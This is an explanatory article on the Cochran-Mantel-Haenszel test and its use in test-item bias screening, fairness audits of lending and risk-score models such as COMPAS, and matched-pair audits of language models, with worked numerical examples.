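The standard procedure comes from *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1988), by Holland and Thayer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest US test maker. The analyst chooses a reference group, usually the majority, and a focal group that might be at a disadvantage. People with the same total score form a stratum, and each stratum has a two-by-two table that counts right and wrong answers to the question in each group.

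Suppose 500 people from each group score 1, 2 or 3 on a four-question quiz. Their answers to one of the questions are:

| Total score | Reference group correct | Focal group correct | Odds ratio, reference to focal | Focal group correct minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.56 | −6.7 |
| 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.50 | −10.0 |
| 3 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 1.71 | −6.7 |

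People who scored 0 or 4 don't affect the result of the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, because everyone who scored 0 got the question wrong and everyone who scored 4 got it right.

Overall, 64% of the reference group and 46% of the focal group answered correctly, a gap of 18 percentage points. Among people with equal scores, the gap was 10 points. The other 8 points came from the larger share of the reference group with high scores. The focal group gave 23.3 fewer correct answers than expected, or 3.2 standard deviations, and the common odds ratio (α) was 1.56.

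ETS converts this ratio to a scale on which zero means no difference:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α).

The result for the quiz question is −1.05. A negative value means the question is harder for the focal group. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so odds ratios of 2 and 1/2 become −1.63 and +1.63. The factor of 2.35 converts the result to the units that ETS already used for question difficulty.

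The testing industry then sorts questions into three categories. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the full rule, which ignores the sign:

- **A (negligible):** the value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero.
- **B (intermediate):** the value is at least 1 and significantly different from zero, but it is either below 1.5 or not significantly greater than 1.
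- **C (large):** the value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

If half of the reference group at some score answers correctly, a value of −1 means that 39.5% of the focal group does, and a value of −1.5 means that 34.6% does. The quiz question falls just inside category B. With a quarter as many people and the same percentages, the shortfall would be 1.6 standard deviations and the question would move to category A. Category A includes both questions with small gaps and questions that too few people answered for the gap to be statistically significant.

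Maeda and Lu examined about 42,000 English and mathematics questions written for US state tests, using ten ability bands instead of a separate stratum for every score. Judged by size alone, 2.7% of the questions reached the threshold of 1 in favour of boys and 3.3% in favour of girls. Only 0.6% in each direction reached 1.5. The rates are low, but the test developers had written the questions to avoid bias.

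A flagged question is not necessarily unfair. If a mathematics test has a few geometry questions and one group is better at geometry than its total score suggests, the screen may flag those questions even though geometry belongs on the test. Maeda and Lu found that many of the words associated with DIF reflected such minor topics. Human reviewers have to decide whether to keep a flagged question, and they often cannot tell why the groups performed differently on it.

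### What the matching score hides

Among people with the same total score, both groups average the same number of correct answers, so if the focal group does worse on one question, it must do better on the others by the same total amount. In the quiz, its 10-point deficit on one question produces a 10-point surplus spread over the other three, even if those three are fair. In a 40-question test, the surplus would average only about a quarter of a point per question, which is too small to matter.

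For the same reason, the screen cannot detect bias when every question is biased against the same group. *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989) gives the example of a test on which one group scores 10% lower than equally knowledgeable people on every question. The procedure would match that group's members with people who know 10% less, and no question would stand out. The total score can be a tainted variable, like a biased supervisor's rating. Detecting a shared bias requires an outside measure, such as job performance, but people who fail a licensing exam never get to do the job.

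The usual remedy for a few bad questions is purification. The analyst removes the flagged questions from the matching score, recalculates everyone's score and repeats the screen. This works if most of the questions are fair. If most share a bias against the focal group, the few fair ones will appear to favour that group, and purification may remove those instead.

Analysts normally include the question being tested in the score used to match candidates, although this looks circular. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, explains that Holland and Thayer justified this for the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty. Under that model, a question that works the same way for both groups satisfies the null hypothesis of the CMH test. If some questions separate strong and weak candidates more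 sharply than others, people with equal scores may differ in ability, and the test can flag a fair question when one group is stronger overall.

The screen can also miss non-uniform DIF, where a question favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers, because the gaps cancel. One remedy is a logistic regression with an interaction term:

log(odds of a correct answer) = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × group + b₃ × ability × group.

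If b₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with ability. Another method, crossing SIBTEST, estimates the score at which the gap reverses, then changes the sign of the gaps on one side of that score so that they add up rather than cancel out. Both methods need a lot of data. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) simulated tests with sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. The regression missed 47% of the questions with non-uniform DIF and crossing SIBTEST missed 42%, mostly in the smaller samples.

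### Common guidelines for the size of a gap

Each method has its own measure of size and its own A, B and C thresholds, so analysts using different methods can put the same question in different categories. Cichrová and colleagues aligned these thresholds using their simulations of 1,008 combinations of conditions. They kept 1 and 1.5 as the thresholds for the Mantel-Haenszel measure because that measure distinguished gaps of different sizes well and depended little on the number of people. They calculated matching thresholds for the other methods.

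The largest change was to a measure based on how much better a logistic regression fits the data when it includes group membership. Its old thresholds of 0.035 and 0.07 put only 27% of the questions with uniform DIF in the right category. New thresholds of 0.010 and 0.021 raised that to 63%, compared with 59% for the Mantel-Haenszel measure.

Some of this improvement is built in, because the "right" categories were derived from the Mantel-Haenszel thresholds. The new guidelines make the methods more consistent, but they do not show that a gap becomes serious at a value of 1.5. The methods also still disagree in some cases. In a health survey of about 180,000 adolescents, 15-year-olds were more likely to report trouble sleeping than 11-year-olds with the same overall level of symptoms. Even under the new thresholds, this gap counted as negligible, moderate or large depending on the measure.

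### The Golden Rule settlement

A few years before Holland and Thayer's paper, ETS had agreed to an approach that did not match people on ability. ETS had written the exam that Illinois used to license insurance agents. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state's insurance director, alleging that the exam was racially biased and unrelated to the job. The parties settled in November 1984. ETS paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*.

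The settlement required ETS to publish results by race and to choose questions as follows:

1. Within each content area, ETS would identify questions that at least 40% of Black, white and all test-takers answered correctly, and on which Black and white test-takers' rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points, allowing for sampling error.
2. It would use these questions first, starting with the smallest racial gap.
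3. It would use other questions only if it ran out, again starting with the smallest gap.

This rule is weak because a fair question can have a large raw gap. Suppose that, in both groups in the quiz example, 10%, 50% and 90% of people at the three score levels get another question right. The raw gap is 16 points because more of the reference group had high scores. A question that half the people at every score level got right would have no gap, but it would not help distinguish people who knew the subject from those who didn't. The settlement's ranking would still place it ahead of the more informative question.

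ETS's lawyer called it an "unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from a difference in performance that a test was biased. In 1987 ETS's president said he had "made a mistake" in approving the settlement. In *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, Linn and Drasgow (1987) applied the settlement's rules to questions from the SAT, a college admissions test. They concluded that the rules were ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

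Shapiro and colleagues, who had been Golden Rule's consultant and lawyers, replied that the settlement made no assumption about bias. They argued that if two questions cover the same material equally well, fairness requires using the one with the smaller racial gap, whatever caused it. This argument resembles the last step of a disparate-impact case, the search for a less harmful alternative. They also objected that the DIF screen only sends questions to reviewers, who have no clear standard for rejecting them.

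In the first results published under the settlement, 83% of white and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. To measure the settlement's effect, Shapiro and colleagues used the CMH test to compare the pass rates of 1985 candidates, who took the old exams, with those of 1987 candidates, who took the new ones, stratifying by education level. Black candidates' pass rates rose by 4.5 standard deviations, while white candidates' rates fell by 0.7, which was not statistically significant. Better preparation among the 1987 Black candidates could also explain their gain, but a generally easier exam is an unlikely explanation because white candidates' pass rates did not improve.

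Shapiro and colleagues also found that the new exams' questions correlated with total scores about as well as the old ones had. This does not necessarily contradict Linn and Drasgow, because ETS had given its usual quality criteria priority over the settlement's ranking, so the Illinois exams did not test the rule on its own. The settlement's rule is a poor way to detect biased questions, but it is more defensible for choosing between equally good questions if the test maker checks their quality separately.

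ETS resisted extending the rule to other exams. In 1987 it began using the DIF screen, including on insurance exams in other states. Neither the rule nor the screen eliminated the gap in results. In 2009 an interest group, the Coalition for Financial Security, reported "double-digit racial disparities" in pass rates on state life insurance exams, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Group Criticizes Agent Licensing Programs* (2009).

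### AI models as test-takers

DIF screening has recently spread to tests that involve AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes it for job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant, where the groups to compare include people with and without earlier access to such tools. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI models themselves as the test-takers.

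The test was HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to get a model to do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or reproduce copyrighted text. A model passed an item if two AI judges both gave its response a perfect safety score. The data covered 81 models and 398 items. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, and closed models with models whose weights are openly available. They used each model's responses to estimate its general ability to refuse harmful requests, then sorted the models into three ability bands, which served as the strata.

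Testing 398 items separately at the 5% level would produce about 20 false positives if the groups did not differ. To prevent this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 complete sets of responses with no group differences and recorded the largest test statistic in each set. They flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums. If there were no DIF, the chance of flagging any item would therefore be about 5%.

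The screen flagged 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar overall ability differed. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests, only one flag remained. Matching within seven subject areas left two flags, both about cybercrime. The closed and open models showed a large impact, with average scores of 0.78 and 0.51, but the screen detected no DIF between them under any matching score.

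The number of flags may have dropped from 13 to one because the overall score combines different abilities. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on what it memorized in training, so two models with the same total may differ in how they handle copyright and cyberattacks. In a separate analysis, a single ability also could not explain the pattern of responses. But the narrower scores have the same limitation as any total score. If one developer's models were worse at refusing all cybercrime requests, matching on the cybercrime score would hide much of that difference. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not claim that the developers' models behave alike.

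The comparison of developers included only 32 models, so the screen could also miss small and moderate gaps. Models from one developer share training methods and are not independent test-takers. The simulations did not account for this, so some of the 13 original flags may have come from treating closely related models as separate evidence.

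## What the test measures in machine-learning decisions

Testing companies settled on the total score as their stratifying factor, but analysts of machine-learning models have several to choose from and disagree about which one makes a comparison fair. Such a model learns from past cases to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and the lender uses the prediction to approve or reject the loan. The CMH test works on counts of these decisions by group just as it does on an employer's hires. Several well-known definitions of fairness differ mainly in what they hold constant, so the choice of strata determines which definition the test checks.

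| Strata | What the analyst compares between groups | Fairness definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Decisions | Demographic parity |
| A permitted factor, such as income | Decisions | Conditional parity |
| What actually happened, such as repayment | Decisions | Equalised odds |
| Score band | What actually happened | Calibration by group |

### Four definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in the combined data. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give an example of a lender that meets this standard and still approves fewer women than men at every income level:

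| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men applying | Share of women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the test gives zero on the combined totals. When stratified by income level, the test shows that the lender approves 64 fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 7.3 standard deviations.

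Conditional parity is the definition that this lender violates. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, start from the point that any claim of discrimination needs a comparison. A woman who compares her treatment only with that of men in the same position is accepting that the firm may treat different positions differently. In symbols, conditional parity requires

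P(approved | group 1, factor = z) = P(approved | group 2, factor = z) for every value z.

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the null hypothesis of the CMH test. The definition does not specify which factors to permit. If the permitted factor is a close stand-in for race, such as a postcode in a segregated city, passing the test is little evidence against discrimination.

Equalised odds makes the true outcome the permitted factor. Ritov and colleagues illustrate it with cannabis charges in Washington State, where Black adults were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour charge. If the two groups used cannabis at different rates, police who charged every user and nobody else would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalised odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares the groups within only one stratum, such as the people who would repay a loan. Both definitions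 require the analyst to know everyone's true outcome, but a lender seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The CMH test can miss a violation of equalised odds when a model is less accurate for one group. Suppose the two strata are people who would repay and people who would default, with 500 women and 500 men in each. Among people who would repay, the model approves 70% of women and 80% of men. Among people who would default, it approves 30% of women and 20% of men. The number of women approved is 25 below the expected number in the first stratum and 25 above it in the second. Each deviation is 3.6 standard deviations, but they cancel, so the CMH statistic is zero. An analyst who wants to check equalised odds should therefore report the two strata separately as well.

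Calibration by group reverses the roles of the decision and the outcome. The analyst checks whether, among people with similar scores, the two groups repaid their loans or reoffended at the same rate.

### COMPAS ratings among defendants who did and did not reoffend

The best-known dispute between these definitions began in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool sold by Northpointe. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the ratings mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters matched the ratings to court and jail records over two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending and a rating of 5 or more as "higher risk".

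ProPublica published the counts for Black and white defendants, which is all the CMH test needs. The deviations, variances and odds ratios in this table follow from those counts:

| | Black defendants rated higher risk | White defendants rated higher risk | Black defendants above the expected number | Variance | Odds ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) | 174.0 | 185.5 | 2.65 |
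| Reoffended | 1,369 of 1,901 (72.0%) | 505 of 966 (52.3%) | 126.4 | 145.1 | 2.35 |
| Sum | | | 300.5 | 330.6 | |

The test statistic is

300.5² / 330.6 = 273.1,

or 16.5 standard deviations, and the common odds ratio is 2.51. COMPAS gave higher ratings to Black defendants both when they went on to reoffend and when they did not. The two deviations have the same sign, so nothing cancels.

Overall, COMPAS rated 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants as higher risk, an odds ratio of 2.68. Black defendants reoffended more often by ProPublica's definition (51% against 39%), but stratifying by reoffending reduces the odds ratio only slightly.

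ProPublica itself compared error rates and ran a logistic regression that controlled for reoffending, age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, in a slightly smaller sample. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, an odds ratio of 1.6, which ProPublica expressed as a 45% higher chance of a higher rating. The fall from 2.5 to 1.6 means the added factors account for part of the gap. Whether that part is justified depends on whether previous offences are a fair control, since a criminal record partly reflects where police patrol and whom they arrest.

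### The same defendants within rating bands

Defenders of a risk score can point out that a judge sees the rating, not the future, and needs a rating to mean the same thing for everyone. To test that, the analyst stratifies by rating and compares how often people reoffended:

| Rating | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended | Black reoffenders above the expected number | Odds ratio, Black to white |
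|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 532 of 1,522 (35.0%) | 461 of 1,600 (28.8%) | 47.9 | 1.33 |
| Medium or high (5–10) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) | 23.5 | 1.18 |

The CMH statistic is now 16.3, or 4.0 standard deviations, and the common odds ratio is 1.25. With more than 6,000 people, the gap is clearly significant, but its weighted average is about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 points when the strata are reoffending and not reoffending.

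Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, so on this measure COMPAS did not exaggerate their risk relative to white defendants'. Some of the remaining gap may come from the width of the bands. White defendants' ratings were concentrated at the low end of the scale and Black defendants' were spread evenly, so the two groups' average ratings probably differed even within a band.

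A perfectly calibrated score can produce the same conflict. Suppose that in both groups, 30% of people with a low rating and 60% of people with a high rating reoffend. The score rates 600 of 1,000 people in group A as high and 300 of 1,000 in group B. Within each rating, the two groups reoffend at the same rate, so the CMH statistic is zero. But 240 of the 520 people in group A who did not reoffend had a high rating (46%), against 120 of the 610 in group B (20%). Stratifying the same 2,000 people by whether they reoffended gives a gap in high ratings of 12.9 standard deviations.

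The conflict comes from a short piece of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as higher risk, and v the share of people with that rating who reoffend. Then the share of non-reoffenders with the same rating, the false positive rate, is

t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If two groups have equal t and v but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives or identifies no reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even with equal t and v, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have been 1.63 times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a higher rating. The actual ratio was 1.91.

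Both comparisons are reasonable. A defendant who is detained unnecessarily has reason to care about the false positive rate, and a judge reading a rating has reason to care about what it predicts. But a tool can meet either standard and still be bad. Wei and Niethammer observe that a completely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure. A coin toss would satisfy equalised odds in Broward County, but it would fail the test within ratings, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants would reoffend in both the heads and tails groups.

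Comparing people with the same rating can also expose problems that the debate about race obscured. Among people COMPAS rated high risk (8–10), 61.2% of men but 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Both analyses use arrests as a record of crime. Wei and Niethammer note that people who reoffend and get caught probably differ from reoffenders as a whole. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some Black defendants in the "reoffended" stratum did the same things as white defendants whom the data count as law-abiding.

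A simpler flaw in ProPublica's dataset is that it excludes people who could not be followed for two full years, unless they had already reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflates the reoffending rates within each rating, but has little effect on false positive rates, because those describe only people who did not reoffend. If reoffenders were overrepresented to the same degree in every group, the true rates in the higher band would be about 54% for Black and 50% for white defendants, instead of 63% and 59%. The odds ratios would stay the same, because the error would multiply both groups' odds by the same factor.

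### Conditional demographic disparity

European courts often compare a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who benefit. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who study law and technology, proposed a measure in this form for discrimination cases about algorithms. They called it conditional demographic disparity. For the invented employer with two openings, the disparity in one opening is

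women's share of the people rejected − women's share of the people hired.

In Opening 1, women are 80 of the 110 people rejected (72.7%) and 120 of the 190 hired (63.2%), a disparity of 0.096. In Opening 2, they are 80 of the 220 rejected (36.4%) and 20 of the 80 hired (25.0%), a disparity of 0.114. The conditional demographic disparity is the average of these two disparities, weighted by the number of applicants for each opening. Both openings had 300 applicants, so it is 0.105. In the combined totals, the disparity is −0.034, so hiring seems to favour women.

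This measure uses the same information as the CMH test. In each stratum, with N applicants, H hires and R rejections, the disparity equals

N × (women expected − women hired) / (H × R).

For Opening 1, that is 300 × 6.67 / (190 × 110), or 0.096 again. The two methods weight the strata differently, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel in both.

Conditional demographic disparity has no significance test, and it would still be 0.105 with a fifth as many applicants in the same proportions. The measure also understates gaps that affect small groups. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and an employer hires 5 of those 20 and 490 of the other 980. Minority applicants are hired at half the rate of the others, but the disparity is only 0.02 because they make up a small share of both the people hired and the people rejected. A court would need the selection rates and a significance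 test as well as the disparity.

### Millions of decisions

An employer with 60 applicants may have too little data for any test. A company whose model makes millions of decisions has the opposite problem. If a lender approves about half of its applicants, the smallest gap that reaches significance at the 5% level shrinks with the square root of the number of people:

| People in each group | Smallest significant gap |
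|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points |

If two groups of a million people each have approval rates of 50.0% and 49.8%, the difference is 2.8 standard deviations, well past the courts' customary threshold, even though the odds ratio is 0.99. With groups that large, almost every real model would fail the test.

The sensible response is to set a minimum gap in advance and test against that instead of against zero, so that a finding depends less on how many customers the lender has. Testing companies already do this, putting an exam question in their most serious category only if its gap is significantly larger than a fixed threshold. A lender could likewise investigate only if the whole confidence interval for the common odds ratio lay below, say, 0.9. Someone would have to defend the choice of 0.9, which would mean arguing about how much inequality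 matters.

Many software audits use a fixed threshold with no significance test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that such a threshold treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000. This problem is greatest for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Asian women, because each added characteristic makes the group smaller.

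The method first counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which initially treats every combination of rates as equally plausible, updates this with the data and uses simulation to estimate the range that probably contains the true difference. It reports a violation if the 95% range excludes zero.

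Some groups are too small for any method to detect disadvantage. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, a group of 10 must have at least 6 rejections to count as disadvantaged. If the model rejects half, the group must have at least 9. If it rejects 90%, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points, using COMPAS data and Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. They split each dataset at random 20 times. The threshold flagged some small groups whose gaps could have been due to chance, and it flagged some of these groups in only some of the splits. It also missed a statistically significant gap of less than 10 points in a large group.

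Their method is a clear improvement for small groups, but it still flags trivial gaps in large ones, because it reports any statistically significant difference. It also tests mainly for demographic parity, so it would not flag the lender that approved fewer women at every income level.

### Checking the same model every month

Companies often monitor a model for as long as they use it, and every check is another chance of a false positive. If a company runs an independent test on a fair model at the 5% level each month, the probability of at least one significant result within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. An analyst might instead repeat the test on all the data collected so far. The false positive rate then rises less because the tests share data, but ten equally spaced tests still raise it to about 19%.

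With twelve planned tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 2.9 standard deviations, which makes a modest gap hard to detect in any single month. A year-end CMH test with months as strata would detect a persistent gap more easily, but the company would have to wait for the result. To act sooner, it can use sequential methods from clinical trials, which divide the permitted 5% false-positive rate among scheduled checks.

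### What a cut-off conceals

The CMH test in its usual form needs a yes-or-no outcome, but many models produce a score. The analyst then has to choose a cut-off, and the result can depend on that choice. When ProPublica counted only ratings of 8 to 10 as risky, the false positive rate fell from 45% to 16% for Black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from about two to about three.

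A cut-off can also completely hide a difference in scores between groups. Suppose half of group A scores 600 and half scores 800, while half of group B scores 690 and half scores 710. A lender with a cut-off of 700 approves 50% of each group, so the CMH statistic is zero. If the lender raises the cut-off to 750, it still approves half of group A but nobody in group B. If it uses the scores to set interest rates as well, the groups will pay different rates even with the cut-off at 700.

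Ritov and colleagues show that if a score satisfies conditional parity, so does any decision that depends only on that score, whatever the cut-off, but parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity in the score. The version of the CMH test for ordered outcomes uses more of the scale, but it compares average scores, which are both 700 in this example.

### When the analyst has to guess people's race

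When lenders estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses, their mistakes tend to make the groups look more alike. Suppose a lender approves 40% of 1,000 Black applicants and 60% of 1,000 white applicants, and the analyst's method mislabels a random fifth of each group. The people labelled Black are then 800 Black and 200 white applicants, with an approval rate of 44%. The rate for people labelled white is 56%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

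Using probabilities instead of labels can make the understatement worse. If the analyst counts each person labelled Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and the reverse for people labelled white, the estimated rates are 46.4% and 53.6%, a gap of only 7.2 points. An analyst who knows the error rates can calculate the true rates of 40% and 60% from the 44% and 56%, but this assumes that the lender treats mislabelled people the same as correctly labelled people of the same race.

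That assumption often fails, and the analysis can then overstate the gap instead. Suppose 800 of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and have a 40% approval rate, while the other 200 live elsewhere and have a 60% rate, the same as all the white applicants. The true rate for Black applicants is 44%, so the gap is 16 points. An analyst who infers race from address will label those 200 people white and report a gap of 20 points.

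If the analyst infers race from surnames and addresses, stratifying by neighbourhood creates a further problem, because only surnames then distinguish people within each stratum. Asking a sample of applicants to state their race is the best check, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't.

### Scores, rankings and many permitted factors

Newer methods try to test conditional parity without cut-offs or strata. Several use kernels, formulas that score how similar two people are. A kernel for income might give a score near 1 to two people who earn almost the same and near 0 to two whose incomes are very different. A kernel test measures similarity in group membership, the model's output and the permitted factors. It removes whatever the permitted factors predict about group membership and output, then checks whether people who are still similar in group membership are also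 still similar in output.

Ritov and colleagues applied a kernel test of this kind to car insurance. They had 98,441 quotes for one hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry and no accidents, and only the ZIP code varied. The permitted factor was risk, measured by insurers' average payout per insured car in each California ZIP code. These payouts covered all drivers in an area, not only those like the teacher. For Allstate, the test gave p-values below 0.001. A CMH test would have required dividing premiums and payouts into bands, because both are continuous. A kernel test does not give the direction or size of an association, so it cannot replace a statement of how much more people in minority neighbourhoods pay.

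Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes Condor, a method for auditing rankings when nobody outside the company can see how the model works. It has three steps:

1. Use kernels to remove the part of the ranking and of group membership that the permitted factors predict.
2. Measure how strongly the remainders are related, on a scale from 0 to 1.
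3. Generate artificial group labels from the permitted factors alone, 1,000 times in the experiments, and count how often they produce a relationship at least as strong.

In simulations with 1,000 people, Condor detected direct influence on the ranking and raised no false alarms when there was none. A further experiment used real COMPAS and Adult records with constructed rankings, and replaced the protected characteristic with random noise. Condor correctly found no dependence, but an older kernel test and a test that compares distances between people both reported one. Ritov and colleagues used the same kernel test, which is a reason to treat their insurance result with some caution, although their data were different.

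Condor's final audit covered five datasets. Most protected characteristics showed no influence, but race did in the Adult data. The "ranking" in that dataset was the recorded outcome, income, so the finding concerns the US labour market rather than an algorithm.

Ferrara pairs Condor with an unconditional test, which ignores the permitted factors. If both tests detect a dependence, Ferrara concludes that the influence is direct. If only the unconditional test does, Ferrara concludes that the influence runs through the permitted factors. A dependence can also appear only after conditioning, as it does for the lender that approved 50% of each sex and for the invented employer, whose totals are not significant although the stratified test is. Ferrara's proof calls this combination "causally impossible", which is too strong because direct and indirect effects can cancel. The proof also assumes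 that the ranking used no relevant information beyond the permitted factors, so a genuine qualification missing from the data could look like direct influence.

Ghassemi and colleagues measure the size of a gap with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. In the example where one group has scores of 600 and 800 and the other has scores of 690 and 710, this means moving everyone in group A by 90 points, so the distance is 90 even though the averages are equal. The analyst calculates a distance for each level of the permitted factor and combines them. Distances are never negative, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

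For the same reason, random variation alone produces a distance above zero, and that distance can be large when levels have few people. The analyst also has to choose a weight for each level, whereas the CMH formula fixes the weights. Ghassemi and colleagues designed the measures mainly for training models. A developer adds the measure to the model's objective as a penalty and decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. On several datasets, this approach generally gave a better balance between accuracy and parity than earlier methods.

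*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses a method from exam screening that avoids dividing continuous factors into bands. It sorts people by a factor such as age and adds up the model's prediction errors in that order, measuring each error from the average. If the model works equally well at every age, the running total fluctuates around zero. If predictions are too high for young people and too low for older ones, the total climbs and then falls back. The method splits the data where the total is furthest from zero and repeats the search within each part. A separate check looks for groups whose predictions are merely less reliable. In simulations, the false positive rate was satisfactory. FairTree is useful for finding unexpected groups for which a model predicts poorly, but it does not test whether two chosen groups get equal decisions at equal levels of a permitted factor.

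### Why no test detects every kind of unfairness

In 2020, the statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a limit on all tests of conditional parity when the permitted factor is continuous. If a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every possible process that satisfies conditional parity, its chance of detecting any particular violation is also at most 5%, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

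No two people share exactly the same value of a continuous factor such as income. A Black applicant who earns $52,310.17 and a white applicant who earns $52,310.92 look equivalent, but a lender could in principle have a rule that approves one of those incomes and rejects the other. The rule could alternate between approval and rejection across the whole income scale in a way that happens to match the racial pattern in the data. Nobody would write such a rule, but a test that must allow for it can never conclude that race made the difference.

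Every useful test therefore excludes some possibilities. Kernel tests work well when decisions change smoothly with the permitted factors. Condor needs an accurate model of how group membership depends on those factors, or its artificial labels will be wrong. The CMH test relies on strata narrow enough that differences within them do not matter. An analyst can check this fairly easily by halving the width of the income bands and seeing whether the common odds ratio changes. If it barely changes, differences within the bands are unlikely to explain the gap.

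## Matched-pair audits of language models

When an analyst stratifies by income, applicants in the same band may still differ in other ways. An auditor who can send applications to the model avoids this problem by submitting each application twice and changing only a cue for race or sex, usually the name. Each pair is then its own stratum.

Researchers have long used matched pairs to test human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Large language models are easier to audit than employers because researchers can cheaply have them evaluate thousands of applications.

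### McNemar's test as a CMH test

In 1947 Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results. It is the CMH test with one pair in each stratum. Suppose each pair has one white-named and one Black-named version of an application, and the model advances H of the two and rejects R. The usual formulas become

expected number of white-named versions advanced = 1 × H / 2

variance = 1 × 1 × H × R / (2² × 1) = H × R / 4.

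If the model advances both versions or neither, the actual number equals the expected number and the variance is zero, so the pair contributes nothing. If it advances only one, the expected number is 1/2, the deviation is +1/2 or −1/2, and the variance is 1/4. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version advances, and c the number in which only the Black-named version does. The deviations add up to (b − c)/2 and the variances to (b + c)/4, so the CMH statistic is

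((b − c)/2)² / ((b + c)/4) = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 pairs:

| White-named version | Black-named version | Pairs | Deviation per pair | Variance per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Advanced | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced | Rejected | 24 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| Rejected | Advanced | 10 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 76 | 0 | 0 |

The statistic is (24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 5.76 (p = 0.016). The model advances 57% of the white-named versions and 50% of the Black-named ones. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 114 of 200 with 100 of 200 would get a statistic of 1.97 (p about 0.16), because differences in résumé quality would count as noise.

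The common odds ratio, b/c, is 2.4. It is based only on the 34 pairs on which the decisions differed, so an auditor should also report the gap in selection rates. That gap is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs, or 7 percentage points.

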